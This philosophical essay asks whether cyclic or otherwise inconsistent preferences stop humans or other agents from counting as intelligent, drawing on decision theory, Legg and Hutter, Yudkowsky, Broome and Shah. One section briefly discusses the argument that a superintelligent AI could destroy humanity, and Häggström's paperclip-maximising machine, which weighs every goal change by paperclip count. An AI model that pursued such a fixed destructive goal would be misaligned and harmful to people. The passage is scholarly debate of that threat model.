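# Do inconsistent preferences disqualify humans or other agents from being intelligent?

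## The question, and the terms it needs

Many writers define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals. Decision theorists, who study how agents choose and how they ought to choose, usually describe an agent's goals with a preference ordering, which is the agent's own ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better. Human preferences often don't form such a ranking. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They answer differently when someone rewords the same offer, and they abandon plans in the morning that they made the night before. These are all examples of inconsistent preferences. If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, and people with inconsistent preferences have no settled goals, then people would seem not to be intelligent.

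Nearly the same objection came up in September 2008, in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Optimization*. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence" and answered in advance. He described an optimisation process as one that steers the future toward outcomes that rank high in its own preference ordering, and intelligence as doing this efficiently. The process's power depends on how improbable such a good result would be by chance. He then noted an exception. In evolution, gene variant A can beat B, which beats C, which beats A. He wrote that nobody can interpret such a system as optimising while it cycles, and that "churning through preference cycles is stupid" unless the states along the way are valuable in themselves.

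A commenter, Lara Foster, replied that humans quite probably often value things in circles, "and therefore aren't performing any optimizations". In her first example, a group of schoolgirls rank Billy above Joey as a boyfriend, Joey above Micky, and Micky above Billy. When another reader asked for a more solid example, she described a man who lives from day to day on the street and thinks he would be better off secure. He takes a tiring job, but once he has the money he is bored and misses the uncertainty.

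One reader replied by quoting Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization and the Singularity*, published on 23 June 2008. In it, Yudkowsky granted that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, so calling either one an optimisation process is an approximation. Other replies disputed the examples. One doubted that Foster's man had a "real" intransitive preference, because he judged his options at different times, when he had more or less money and was more or less tired. Another reader imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner food, water or a good book every few hours. A sensible prisoner rotates among them, because a second meal is worth little right after the first.

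Yudkowsky answers by accepting that humans are inconsistent and relaxing the requirements for being an optimiser. The jailer example is an argument against the inconsistency itself, and it leaves those requirements unchanged.

### The objection in steps

Foster wrote about optimising, and she allowed in the same comment that humans optimise some things, sometimes. Joined to Yudkowsky's definition and put at full strength, her objection runs:

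1. To be intelligent is to steer efficiently toward outcomes higher in one's preference ordering.
2. Cyclic preferences give no ordering.
3. Human preferences contain cycles.
4. So humans are not intelligent.

Anyone who rejects step 1 needs a different account of intelligence. Intelligence might be skill at achieving one's aims, whether or not those aims fit together (instrumental competence), or it might be whatever mental tests measure. A milder response is to keep the definition but treat it as an ideal that real agents approach. Yudkowsky takes a similar approach at the end of *Optimization*, where he compares the concept to expected utility, which nobody maximises perfectly either. The dispute is then about how far an agent can fall short of the ideal and still be intelligent.

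Step 2 is nearly true by definition, since no ranking of three outcomes from worst to best can match preferences that run in a circle through all three. But a circle may affect only part of an agent's ranking. A woman with circular preferences among three flats may still prefer each of them to sleeping in the street, so she lacks a ranking only among the flats. There is also some dispute about how much the circle matters even there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the argument that such preferences give no guidance for choosing among all three options, because each option loses to another. It also gives a critic's reply that preferences can guide choice while meeting conditions much weaker than full transitivity.

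An experimenter might deny step 3 by saying that the circles in the data are slips, or changes of circumstance like the one in the jailer example. The philosopher Donald Davidson denied it on conceptual grounds, by analogy with length. He asked what it would mean to measure length with a number if "longer than" were not transitive. He thought we have to interpret "longer than" so that it comes out transitive, and that the same is true of "preferred to". On that view, an observer who reports a circle has misread the person. A weaker objection is that the circles are real but few, or confined to unusual situations.

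Someone who accepts all three premises can still dispute the inference to step 4. The premises establish that humans lack an ordering wherever their preferences are circular. To conclude that humans are not intelligent at all, a defender of the argument has to add that a ranking that fails for some options does not count as a ranking.

### Preferences, axioms and utility

A preference here is a comparison an agent makes between two things, such as Maria preferring tea to coffee. Just liking tea is not a preference in this sense, because it involves no comparison. A diagram in the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* shows economists' basic picture of choice. An agent ranks some foods, circumstances rule out a few of them, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one left.

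Some economists have gone further and identified preference with choice itself. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take preference to be a judgement that explains choice. The difference affects step 3, because if preference is just choice, then picking up the wrong item at the supermarket by accident counts as preferring it, and circular preferences become easy to find.

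Decision theorists set out conditions, called axioms, that rational preferences should meet. One axiom, completeness, requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. This is plausible for a diner choosing from a menu, but less so elsewhere. Many people could not say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. And a shopper who knows which of five coats she likes best has no need to rank the other four. *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built the modern theory, called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as true was an appropriate idealisation. Incomplete preferences differ from circular ones because someone with a gap in her ranking may be able to fill it later without contradiction.

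Transitivity requires that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a buyer compares three cars in pairs, and notices speed most in the first pair, safety in the second, and beauty in the third. His preferences may well be circular. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that there is no reason for transitivity to hold in such a case. John Broome, another philosopher, replies that a fully described option cannot become better or worse merely because of what it is compared with. If the comparison does change how the buyer sees a car, that belongs in the description of the option, and the circle disappears. This is a more careful version of what the commenters told Foster about her man on the street. The usual practical argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it began with and less money.

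When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can give each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function. For Maria, tea could get 2 and coffee 1, or tea 900 and coffee 3, because only the order of the numbers matters at this stage. If preferences form a circle, no utility function exists, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

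Most choices involve chance, and a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to settle them. You might prefer visiting Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but that ranking doesn't determine whether you would swap a certain trip to Bangkok for a gamble between the other two. Two more axioms deal with gambles. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. This is plausible even when the worst outcome is death and only ten dollars is otherwise at stake, because people do cross a road to pick up a dropped ten-dollar bill. Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. Suppose Anna prefers apple pie to ice cream and must name one before her host tosses a coin. On heads she gets the dessert she named, and on tails she gets fruit. The fruit is the same whichever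 she names, so she should still name the pie.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these four conditions are exactly what it takes for an agent to look like a maximiser. If someone's preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, then there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, and if they break any of the four, there is none. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

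EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

The holiday example shows where the numbers come from. We can set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If you are indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has the same value as the lottery, which is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. A scale from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4, would work equally well. The theorem does not imply that you do this calculation in your head, or that the numbers measure pleasure. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent.

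Step 1 does not require full coherence. The French economist Maurice Allais showed in the early 1950s that ordinary choices conflict with the independence axiom. In one version, with a hundred lottery tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The second choice is the first with a $2,400 prize on the same 66 tickets removed from both sides, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer $2,400 on 34 tickets too. No utility function makes both of their choices maximise expected utility. But a person who chooses this way can still rank all four options from worst to best without going in a circle, so the objection as stated does not apply to her.

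### Four kinds of inconsistency

Cycles are the only inconsistency in step 2, and step 2 is right that an agent has no highest-ranked outcome to steer toward among the outcomes in a cycle. But people often mean something other than cycles when they call human preferences inconsistent.

Preferences can depend on wording. A patient may accept an operation when the surgeon tells her that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but refuse when he tells her that 10 in 100 die. She may have a sound ranking of her options under each description, but the two rankings differ even though the outcomes are the same. It is therefore unclear which ranking to use to judge whether she is getting what she wants.

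A man sets his alarm for six because he would rather run than sleep, but at six he would rather sleep, though he has learned nothing overnight. This is a reversal over time, and here too his preferences may be ordered at each moment. To conclude from such reversals that he has no goals, we would need a premise about how long a preference must last to count as a goal, and step 2 doesn't include one. Foster's man on the street is harder to classify because he did learn something, namely what security was like.

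Choices can also vary at random. Someone who takes tea on three mornings out of four and coffee on the fourth may have a steady, mild preference for tea and a wandering attention. Random variation can also look like a cycle. If a person with no preference among A, B and C tosses a coin to choose from each of the three pairs, eight patterns of choice are possible and two of them are cycles, so she will appear to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time. An observer who sees each choice only once cannot then tell her from the car buyer, so a single cycle is weak evidence for step 3.

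### What "intelligence" might mean

The argument also depends on what "intelligence" means. In step 1, it means a capacity to reach goals. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that if intelligence is defined by shaping the world, a man becomes less intelligent the moment he loses his limbs. Yudkowsky answered that the man loses power, whereas intelligence is how efficiently he uses the means he has left.

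Psychologists often use "intelligence" to mean what IQ tests measure, roughly how well a person solves set problems compared with other people. The test's designer fixes the goal, a correct answer, so the test-taker's own ranking of outcomes hardly affects the score. Someone could score very high and still have cyclic preferences over flats. Whether high scorers have fewer cycles is an empirical question.

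People also use "intelligent" to mean rational. Collins explains in *Rationality* that economists call preferences rational when they respect certain principles, which does not mean that decisions are reasonable or self-interested. Allais held, more broadly, that a man acts rationally if he pursues ends that do not contradict one another and uses means appropriate to those ends. Skill at reaching goals concerns the means, while cycles are a defect in the ends. If "intelligent" in step 4 meant "rational" in the economist's sense, the conclusion would follow at once from step 3, but it would mean only that people with cyclic preferences have cyclic preferences. The objection threatens human intelligence only if a defect in people's ends also takes away their skill at reaching goals.

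## What definitions of intelligence as goal achievement require of preferences

Whether inconsistent preferences count against an agent's intelligence depends partly on who sets the goals. Some writers define intelligence as something like performance on an IQ test, with goals set from outside the agent. Others score an agent against its own ranking of outcomes, in which case a cycle in its preferences can change the score.

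### Goals set by the environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs and machines. They looked for what existing definitions had in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. Each round, the player guesses how many will land heads, keeps both coins if right, and gets nothing if wrong. The guess is the action, the sight of the fallen coins is the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the player does best by always guessing one head.

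Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester often can't tell an agent what the goal is. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can hand out treats until the dog works out what earns them. In one sense the dog always has the same goal, to get treats, and the trainer decides what it has to do to get them.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(π), is a weighted total of how well it does in every environment:

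Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Σ means adding up the results for all environments in E.

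K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they think an intelligent agent favours simple explanations. For example, a person given 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58.

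Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. The actual measure sums over all environments, so a high score depends heavily on doing well in many of them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

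No term in Legg and Hutter's formula stands for the agent's own preferences. They place no limits on how the agent works inside, and they mention a human pushing buttons on a keyboard as one possible agent. Two people who push the same buttons get the same score, even if only one of them has cyclic preferences among flats. Lara Foster's objection assumes that the ordering is the agent's own. Legg and Hutter's definition also requires an ordering, but the rewards supply it, and rewards can't form a cycle because they are numbers.

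Inconsistency can still lower the score if it changes what the agent does. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much reward as resting twice. A man who always plans to climb next round, but always rests when it comes, would miss the larger reward and score the same as someone who never thought of climbing.

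Nobody can calculate a human's score, because no program can compute K in general. The score also depends on the reference machine. AIXI is an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine used to define it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that on a different, suitably chosen machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any policy that a computer could follow can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They did this by giving heavy weight to an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from a chosen course of action. So nobody can use the formula to prove that humans are highly intelligent, but it also gives no reason to score them lower for having cyclic preferences.

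### Able to earn the reward but unwilling

A chess grandmaster who thinks the coin game is silly might call out numbers at random. She would then score no better than someone who couldn't work out the odds.

Legg and Hutter anticipated this. They allowed that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without wanting to use its intelligence, but replied that such intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". That reply is sensible for people who want to build useful machines, but less satisfying here, because a low score could reflect either a lack of ability or a lack of interest. The formula has no term for what the agent wants, but those wants affect the score whenever they lead the agent away from the reward.

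Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, made the problem more visible by adding punishments, which are rewards below zero. Every environment then has a counterpart with the sign of every reward reversed. They chose a reference machine that gives both environments the same complexity, and therefore the same weight. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so its scores cancel and its total is exactly 0. An agent that seeks punishments as skilfully as another seeks rewards gets the negative of the other's score.

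A negative score seems odd for such a skilful agent. Alexander and Hutter compare the agent to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. They suggest that one could drop the minus sign and assume that the agent wanted the punishments. They regard both versions as valid, with the signed score measuring performance and the unsigned score measuring how consistently an agent can push rewards to one extreme. Dropping the sign makes the punishment-seeker's score positive but leaves the bored grandmaster's at 0.

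In arguing for this symmetry, Alexander and Hutter also imagine an agent that tosses a coin when it enters an environment. If the coin lands heads, the agent pursues rewards for as long as it is there, and if it lands tails, it pursues punishments. Its score is the average of a number and its negative, so it is 0, and reversing the sign doesn't change it. Yet in any single environment the agent is as skilful as one that always wants the same thing. A tester who knew how each toss had landed could detect this skill by scoring the heads and tails environments separately, so the overall score of 0 is poor evidence that the agent lacks ability.

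### Scoring an agent by its own ranking

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, from *Optimization*, avoids the problem of the bored grandmaster because it scores an agent by what the agent itself prefers. To calculate it, we count the possible states that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it brought about, and divide by the number of all possible states. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The power is the negative of that number's logarithm to base 2:

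power in bits = −log₂(states at least as good as the one reached ÷ all states)

Each extra bit means that half as many states are as good as the one reached. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as this power relative to the resources used, and suggests dividing the power by the resources. That is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though human engineers can't yet build a butterfly. One of his readers pointed out that without such a correction, the "best" method would usually be to try every possibility. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, leave resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the human.

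The following numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible states and an agent ranks them all without ties. If it reaches the single best state, its power is −log₂(1/1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. Now suppose that its top three states form a cycle, although it prefers each of them to all the rest. There is no longer a best state to reach. But we can treat the three as one tier, as if they were tied, and then reaching any of them is worth −log₂(3/1,000,000), or 18.3 bits. The agent has lost about 1.6 bits, and a random pick would still match its result only three times in a million. Larger cycles at the top cost more:

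| States in the top cycle | Power for reaching one of them |
|---|---|
| None (a single best state) | 19.9 bits |
| 3 | 18.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit |
| 1,000,000 (every state) | 0 bits |

When the cycle includes every state, all outcomes are in the same tier, and the agent's power is zero whatever it does. Foster's full conclusion follows only in that extreme case.

Yudkowsky's measure assumes a ranking, and the tiers are an addition to it. An alternative is to count only the state the agent reached and the states it directly prefers to that one. In a cycle of three, the agent directly prefers one other state to the one it reached, so the count would be two and the power 18.9 bits. The tier is the more cautious choice because an agent in the cycle can get from any of the three states to any other by steps that it prefers.

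The cycle's position in the ranking also matters. An agent that reaches its best state gets 19.9 bits even if there is a cycle among its worst thousand. If it only reaches the state in 1,000th place, it gets 10.0 bits whether or not its top three form a cycle, since a thousand states are at least as good either way. Circular preferences among three flats therefore lower a woman's score only if she ends up in one of those flats.

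Going round a preference cycle is worse than just having one. Suppose the agent uses ten units of effort to reach the top three, gaining about 1.8 bits per unit. If it then uses another ten units moving among the three, it gains no more bits, and the average falls to about 0.9 bits per unit. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that churning through preference cycles is stupid.

The patient whose ranking depends on the surgeon's wording has a different score under each ranking. An outcome she ranks first under one description and 500,000th under the other is worth either 19.9 bits or 1 bit. The man with the alarm clock likewise has one score by his evening ranking and another by his morning one. When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking is not enough. Yudkowsky notes that we then need a utility function to judge a mind's plans, and people who choose as Allais described don't have one. We can still measure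 their power over outcomes that are certain.

The number of bits also depends on how we divide up the world. Suppose the top three states are flats, and an observer decides to distinguish 1,000 colours of paint in each. The top tier now has 3,000 states out of 1,002,997, and reaching it is worth only 8.4 bits, although the agent has done nothing different. Yudkowsky accepts that the measure is relative to a way of counting states, and that nobody can measure optimisation exactly outside small, formal domains. The figures therefore mean little for real people. However we count, though, adding states to the cycle that an agent ends up in can only reduce its power, and the power reaches zero only when the cycle includes every state we count, so on this definition inconsistency lowers measurable intelligence by degrees.

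### Intelligence as efficiency

Other writers use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, but don't give a formula. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He uses this meaning to state the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) could be.

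Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every future day except Tuesdays. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but he says the man could reason impeccably about how to achieve his goals, and so could be very intelligent. Bostrom's point is about strange goals, but the man's preference between the two pains also reverses overnight, though he has learned nothing new. So at least one kind of inconsistent agent can be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

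Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", and treats the two as synonyms. He cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, whatever goes on inside it. He says that humans are not built around a utility function, but also calls human minds our only real model of general intelligence, so he evidently sees no conflict between lacking a utility function and being intelligent. He informally suggests that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test, someone who always ends up in one of the same three flats has a goal, even if she can never settle on one of them.

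*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the sharp separation between intelligence and values that the orthogonality thesis rests on. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If so, a defect in an agent's goals might make it worse at finding ways to achieve them, as Foster's objection requires. But values can shape what an animal learns without forming a consistent ranking. A bird needs food and safety, so it has reason to learn where the berries are and where the hawks hunt, even if it has no fixed preference between eating and hiding.

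### Whether reaching goals is enough

These definitions all treat intelligence as how well an agent reaches goals. In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, an Oxford student thesis, Guan argues that good performance isn't enough for intelligence. A student can solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure her teacher gave her, and a man can make a lot of money because house prices rise in his neighbourhood. Neither needs much intelligence to get what they want.

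Legg and Hutter's answer to these cases is that neither the student nor the homeowner will score well across a wide range of environments, because the student will fail when the problem changes and the homeowner won't be as lucky in most other situations. They also don't judge intelligence by success on a single occasion. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes one after another, asks "Yes or No?" each time, and hands over the note if the player says yes. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. For Legg and Hutter, yes is still the intelligent answer, even though a dim player who says no would survive by luck.

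The homeowner is a harder case for Yudkowsky's measure, at least if we apply it to one outcome. His windfall might be worth many bits, and he made hardly any effort to get it. Yudkowsky could reply that we should call something an optimiser only if thinking about its goals helps us predict what will happen, and thinking about the homeowner's goals doesn't help us predict a rise in house prices. Guan proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt. On that view, a change in someone's preferences might be a sign of intelligence.

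Müller and Cannon object to the definitions on other grounds. The mathematician Häggström (2021) sets out and disputes their objection in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon use "instrumental intelligence" for the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. They use "general intelligence" for a collection of cognitive abilities that matches or exceeds the human level in all relevant respects and includes the ability to reason about which goals to have.

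Müller and Cannon drew this distinction to criticise an argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. People who make the argument assume that AI will greatly exceed humans in almost every domain, which is a claim about general intelligence. They also assume that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which Müller and Cannon think is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. A machine that surpassed humans in every domain would also reason better about ethics, so it could reconsider a destructive goal.

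Häggström replies that he can hardly think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and argues that even its reflection on that goal would be instrumental. The machine can consider whether to care about ecosystems instead, but it will decide by working out which choice leads to more paperclips. It might even agree to change its goal if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it otherwise and promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return.

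If Müller and Cannon are right that reasoning about goals is part of intelligence, then someone who never notices that her preferences are circular has a weakness in one intellectual ability, though she may be strong in many others. Since they measure general intelligence against human abilities, humans can't fall short of it just by having typical human preferences.

Häggström's view looks more threatening to humans, but it doesn't require them to have final goals to be intelligent. He suggests that people are flexible about their goals partly because they are confused about what their final goals are, "if we even have final goals, which is open to debate". Foster's objection seems to return if humans have none, but Häggström claims only that intelligence serves one goal or another, and a goal can be small and temporary. A woman who doesn't know what she ultimately wants from life can still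 want to catch the 8:15 train, and she can be good or bad at working out how to catch it.

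## Whether an agent with inconsistent preferences has goals at all

By Yudkowsky's measure, someone with cyclic preferences still has plenty of goals, as long as the inconsistency is confined to the options in the cycle. A critic would say that it spreads to others. Suppose the woman who prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A would pay £10 for each move she prefers. She starts with flat A and £100. She prefers flat C with £90 to that, flat B with £80 to flat C with £90, and flat A with £70 to flat B with £80. But like anyone else, she also prefers flat A with £100 to flat A with £70, so the cycle now includes sums of money as well as flats. Three more moves would add flat A with £40. This is the arithmetic behind the money pump. Anything else she would trade for money, such as her free time, can enter the cycle in the same way.

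If her preferences are circular across enough of her options, she has nothing to aim at. Whatever she brings about, she prefers something else, and a few steps later she prefers what she started with. An observer might say that she is trying to save money or to get flat A, but each description fits only some of her choices. The critic concludes that she has no goals, so it makes no sense to ask how skilfully she pursues them.

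This argument works only if she accepts each of these trades whenever someone offers it. If she sees where the trades lead and refuses the third, she doesn't end up back where she started with less money. But the critic can still ask what justifies saying she has goals if her choices don't form a ranking.

### Whether humans have a hidden utility function

In March 2014, two readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued about whether humans have a utility function. They were commenting on a post that asked how to ban pornography without banning erotica, as an exercise in making vague concepts precise enough for an AI. One reader suggested that an AI could work out a person's utility function and maximise it. The other replied that humans don't have one, because their preferences violate transitivity and independence and shift with wording and social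 pressure. For example, people on holiday will pay to learn early whether they got a job, though they can't act on the news until they return.

The defender of utility functions had a good answer to the holiday example. Uncertainty makes people nervous, which is unpleasant, so paying to end the uncertainty can be worth the money. For circular choices, the defender used a comparison with Deep Blue, which often plays moves that are not the best available, though we still say it is trying to win. Similarly, someone who makes intransitive choices may have transitive values and pursue them imperfectly.

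The sceptic asked why anyone should credit people with transitive preferences that their choices don't show. Nothing we know about the brain suggests that it contains a perfect utility function that we carry out badly. The sceptic proposed instead that separate modules in the mind have conflicting preferences and often settle a choice before the person has thought about it. On this view, a slower, more rational system sometimes intervenes to stop the person from cycling through the same choices and losing money. Such people choose transitively much of the time, but what they choose depends on which options they see first.

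The defender replied with the example of a chess program that uses quick rules, such as "check when you can", to save time, and a ten-move search when it has time to spare. The program has two systems and plays imperfectly, but its goal is still to win. But we know that goal before we look at the program's moves, because the rules of chess define winning and a programmer built the machine to win. We have no rulebook that defines what a person's modules are for. If one module pushes a person to eat cake and another pushes them to be thin, there may be no further fact about which module is making the mistake.

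The defender also could see no meaningful definition of intelligence without a utility function, and concluded that since humans are approximately intelligent, they must approximately have one. Foster uses the same premise to argue that humans are not intelligent, because they lack a utility function. We are much surer that humans are intelligent than we are of any definition of intelligence, so anyone who accepts the premise has more reason to agree with the defender than with Foster. But an approximate utility function only has to fit most of what a person does, so a person can have one and still have a few preference cycles. Even the defender's argument, then, gives no reason to think that inconsistent people can't be intelligent.

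Another LessWrong reader went further, arguing that only the preferences people state can be inconsistent, and that reflection will reveal a consistent set underneath. For example, a person may say that killing is never acceptable, then make an exception for self-defence. On this reader's view, the person has corrected their answer, but their preference hasn't changed. Someone replied that they had thought about the matter for years and still had preferences that violated independence and continuity. Unless the reader can say how much more reflection would reveal that person's real preferences, no evidence could count against the claim that everyone's real preferences are consistent. Even when reflection produces a consistent ranking, the person may have made it up while reflecting rather than found it.

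### Describing the circle away

Some circular preferences stop being circular once we describe the options properly. One example is the prisoner whose jailer brings food, water or a book. To use invented numbers, suppose the jailer comes every four hours and offers two of the three. Each is worth one point for every four hours the prisoner has gone without it.

| Visit | Food | Water | Book | Offer | Choice |
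|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Food or water | Food |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Water or book | Water |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Book or food | Book |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Food or water | Food |

The prisoner takes the more valuable thing every time, but a guard who noted only the names of the things would record that he prefers food to water, water to the book, and the book to food. If the prisoner had kept to a fixed ranking, with food first and the book last, he would have taken food on the third visit and got two points instead of three. He ranks options such as "a meal after twelve hours without one", and that ranking is not circular.

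The guard can test this explanation by feeding the prisoner just before the first visit. If the prisoner's choices depend on what he has gone without, he should then choose water. If he still went round the circle when he was equally hungry, thirsty and bored each time, his preferences really would be circular. Grace (2021) describes a similar case in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A traveller who pays to go to Paris and back ends up where she began with less money, as she would in a money pump, but she wanted the trip.

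Broome, who dealt with the car buyer's circle in the same way, gives a harder example. Maurice would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because turning down the Alps to stay at home would be cowardly. His circle disappears if we treat "staying at home after turning down the Alps" and "staying at home after turning down Rome" as two different options.

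Once we allow this, it is hard to know where to stop. The AI researcher Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that we can describe any behaviour at all as maximising a utility function. The method has four steps:

1. Write down everything the agent would do in every situation.
2. Describe each option by the whole history that led up to it, so that no option ever comes up twice.
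3. Give the number 1 to each action the agent would take, and 0 to each action it would reject.
4. Note that the agent always takes the action with the highest number.

In symbols, U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the woman chooses flat A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday, and C over A on Wednesday. Step 2 treats "A on Monday" and "A on Wednesday" as different options, so the first can get 1 and the second 0. The numbers never conflict, so she counts as a perfect maximiser. The axioms about gambles don't prevent this, because a record of what she did contains no choices between gambles over whole histories.

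The same method works for a robot that does nothing but twitch, and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Shah points out that neither seems to have a goal, though each maximises its own utility function perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise notes that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the whole resulting history above all others. If having a utility function in this loose sense were enough for having goals, Foster's objection would fail, but only because anything would then count as having goals, including twitching robots and rocks.

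The defender on LessWrong had run into this problem when the sceptic remarked that one could always invent a utility function for someone, such as a strong preference for stepping off with the left foot after seeing a deodorant advertisement on a Tuesday that is a Dutch politician's birthday. The defender answered that a person's utility function should be the one that makes their behaviour look most intelligent compared with a random agent's, and conceded that simple functions might have to count for more.

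### Which differences may count

Broome's own remedy treats two options as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable for Maurice to care whether he is being a coward, and for the prisoner to care whether he has just eaten. It isn't reasonable to care whether a flat is on offer on a Monday or a Wednesday when nothing else has changed, so the woman's preferences are still circular. But this remedy requires us to decide what is reasonable to care about before we can say whether someone is consistent. That is a problem in the case of Parfit's man, who doesn't mind future agony as long as it falls on a Tuesday. By Broome's rule, agony on a Tuesday and the same agony on a Wednesday are one outcome, so the man is inconsistent, even though he may care very much about the difference and arrange his life around it with great skill.

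The philosopher James Dreier suggests asking people which differences they had in mind. If the woman says that the day of the week meant nothing to her, we can hold her to that. This allows for odd preferences, but it doesn't work with a dog or a baby, and adults can invent a reason afterwards.

A stricter rule would let a utility function depend only on the state of the world at a given time, and not on how it came about. The woman's flats then get one number each, and no set of numbers fits her choices. The prisoner's choices can still fit a utility function, since his hunger is part of the present state. But the rule is too strict for people, who often care about the past. A runner who wants to finish a marathon doesn't want a taxi to the finishing line, even if it would leave her in the same place with the same medal. Shah also objects that we would need a further reason to assume that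 an agent cares only about states.

### Whether goals help to predict what an agent does

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is to ask whether the utility function is informative. The function Shah constructs is not, because we have to know everything the agent would do before we can write it down.

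The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of the mind on this question. He holds that an agent has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He calls this taking the intentional stance. Someone playing a chess computer can't trace its circuits, but can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett contrasts this with a lectern, which we already know will stay put. We could also predict this by saying that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but the belief and the desire would add nothing to what we knew. Attributing beliefs and desires to the twitching robot adds nothing for the same reason.

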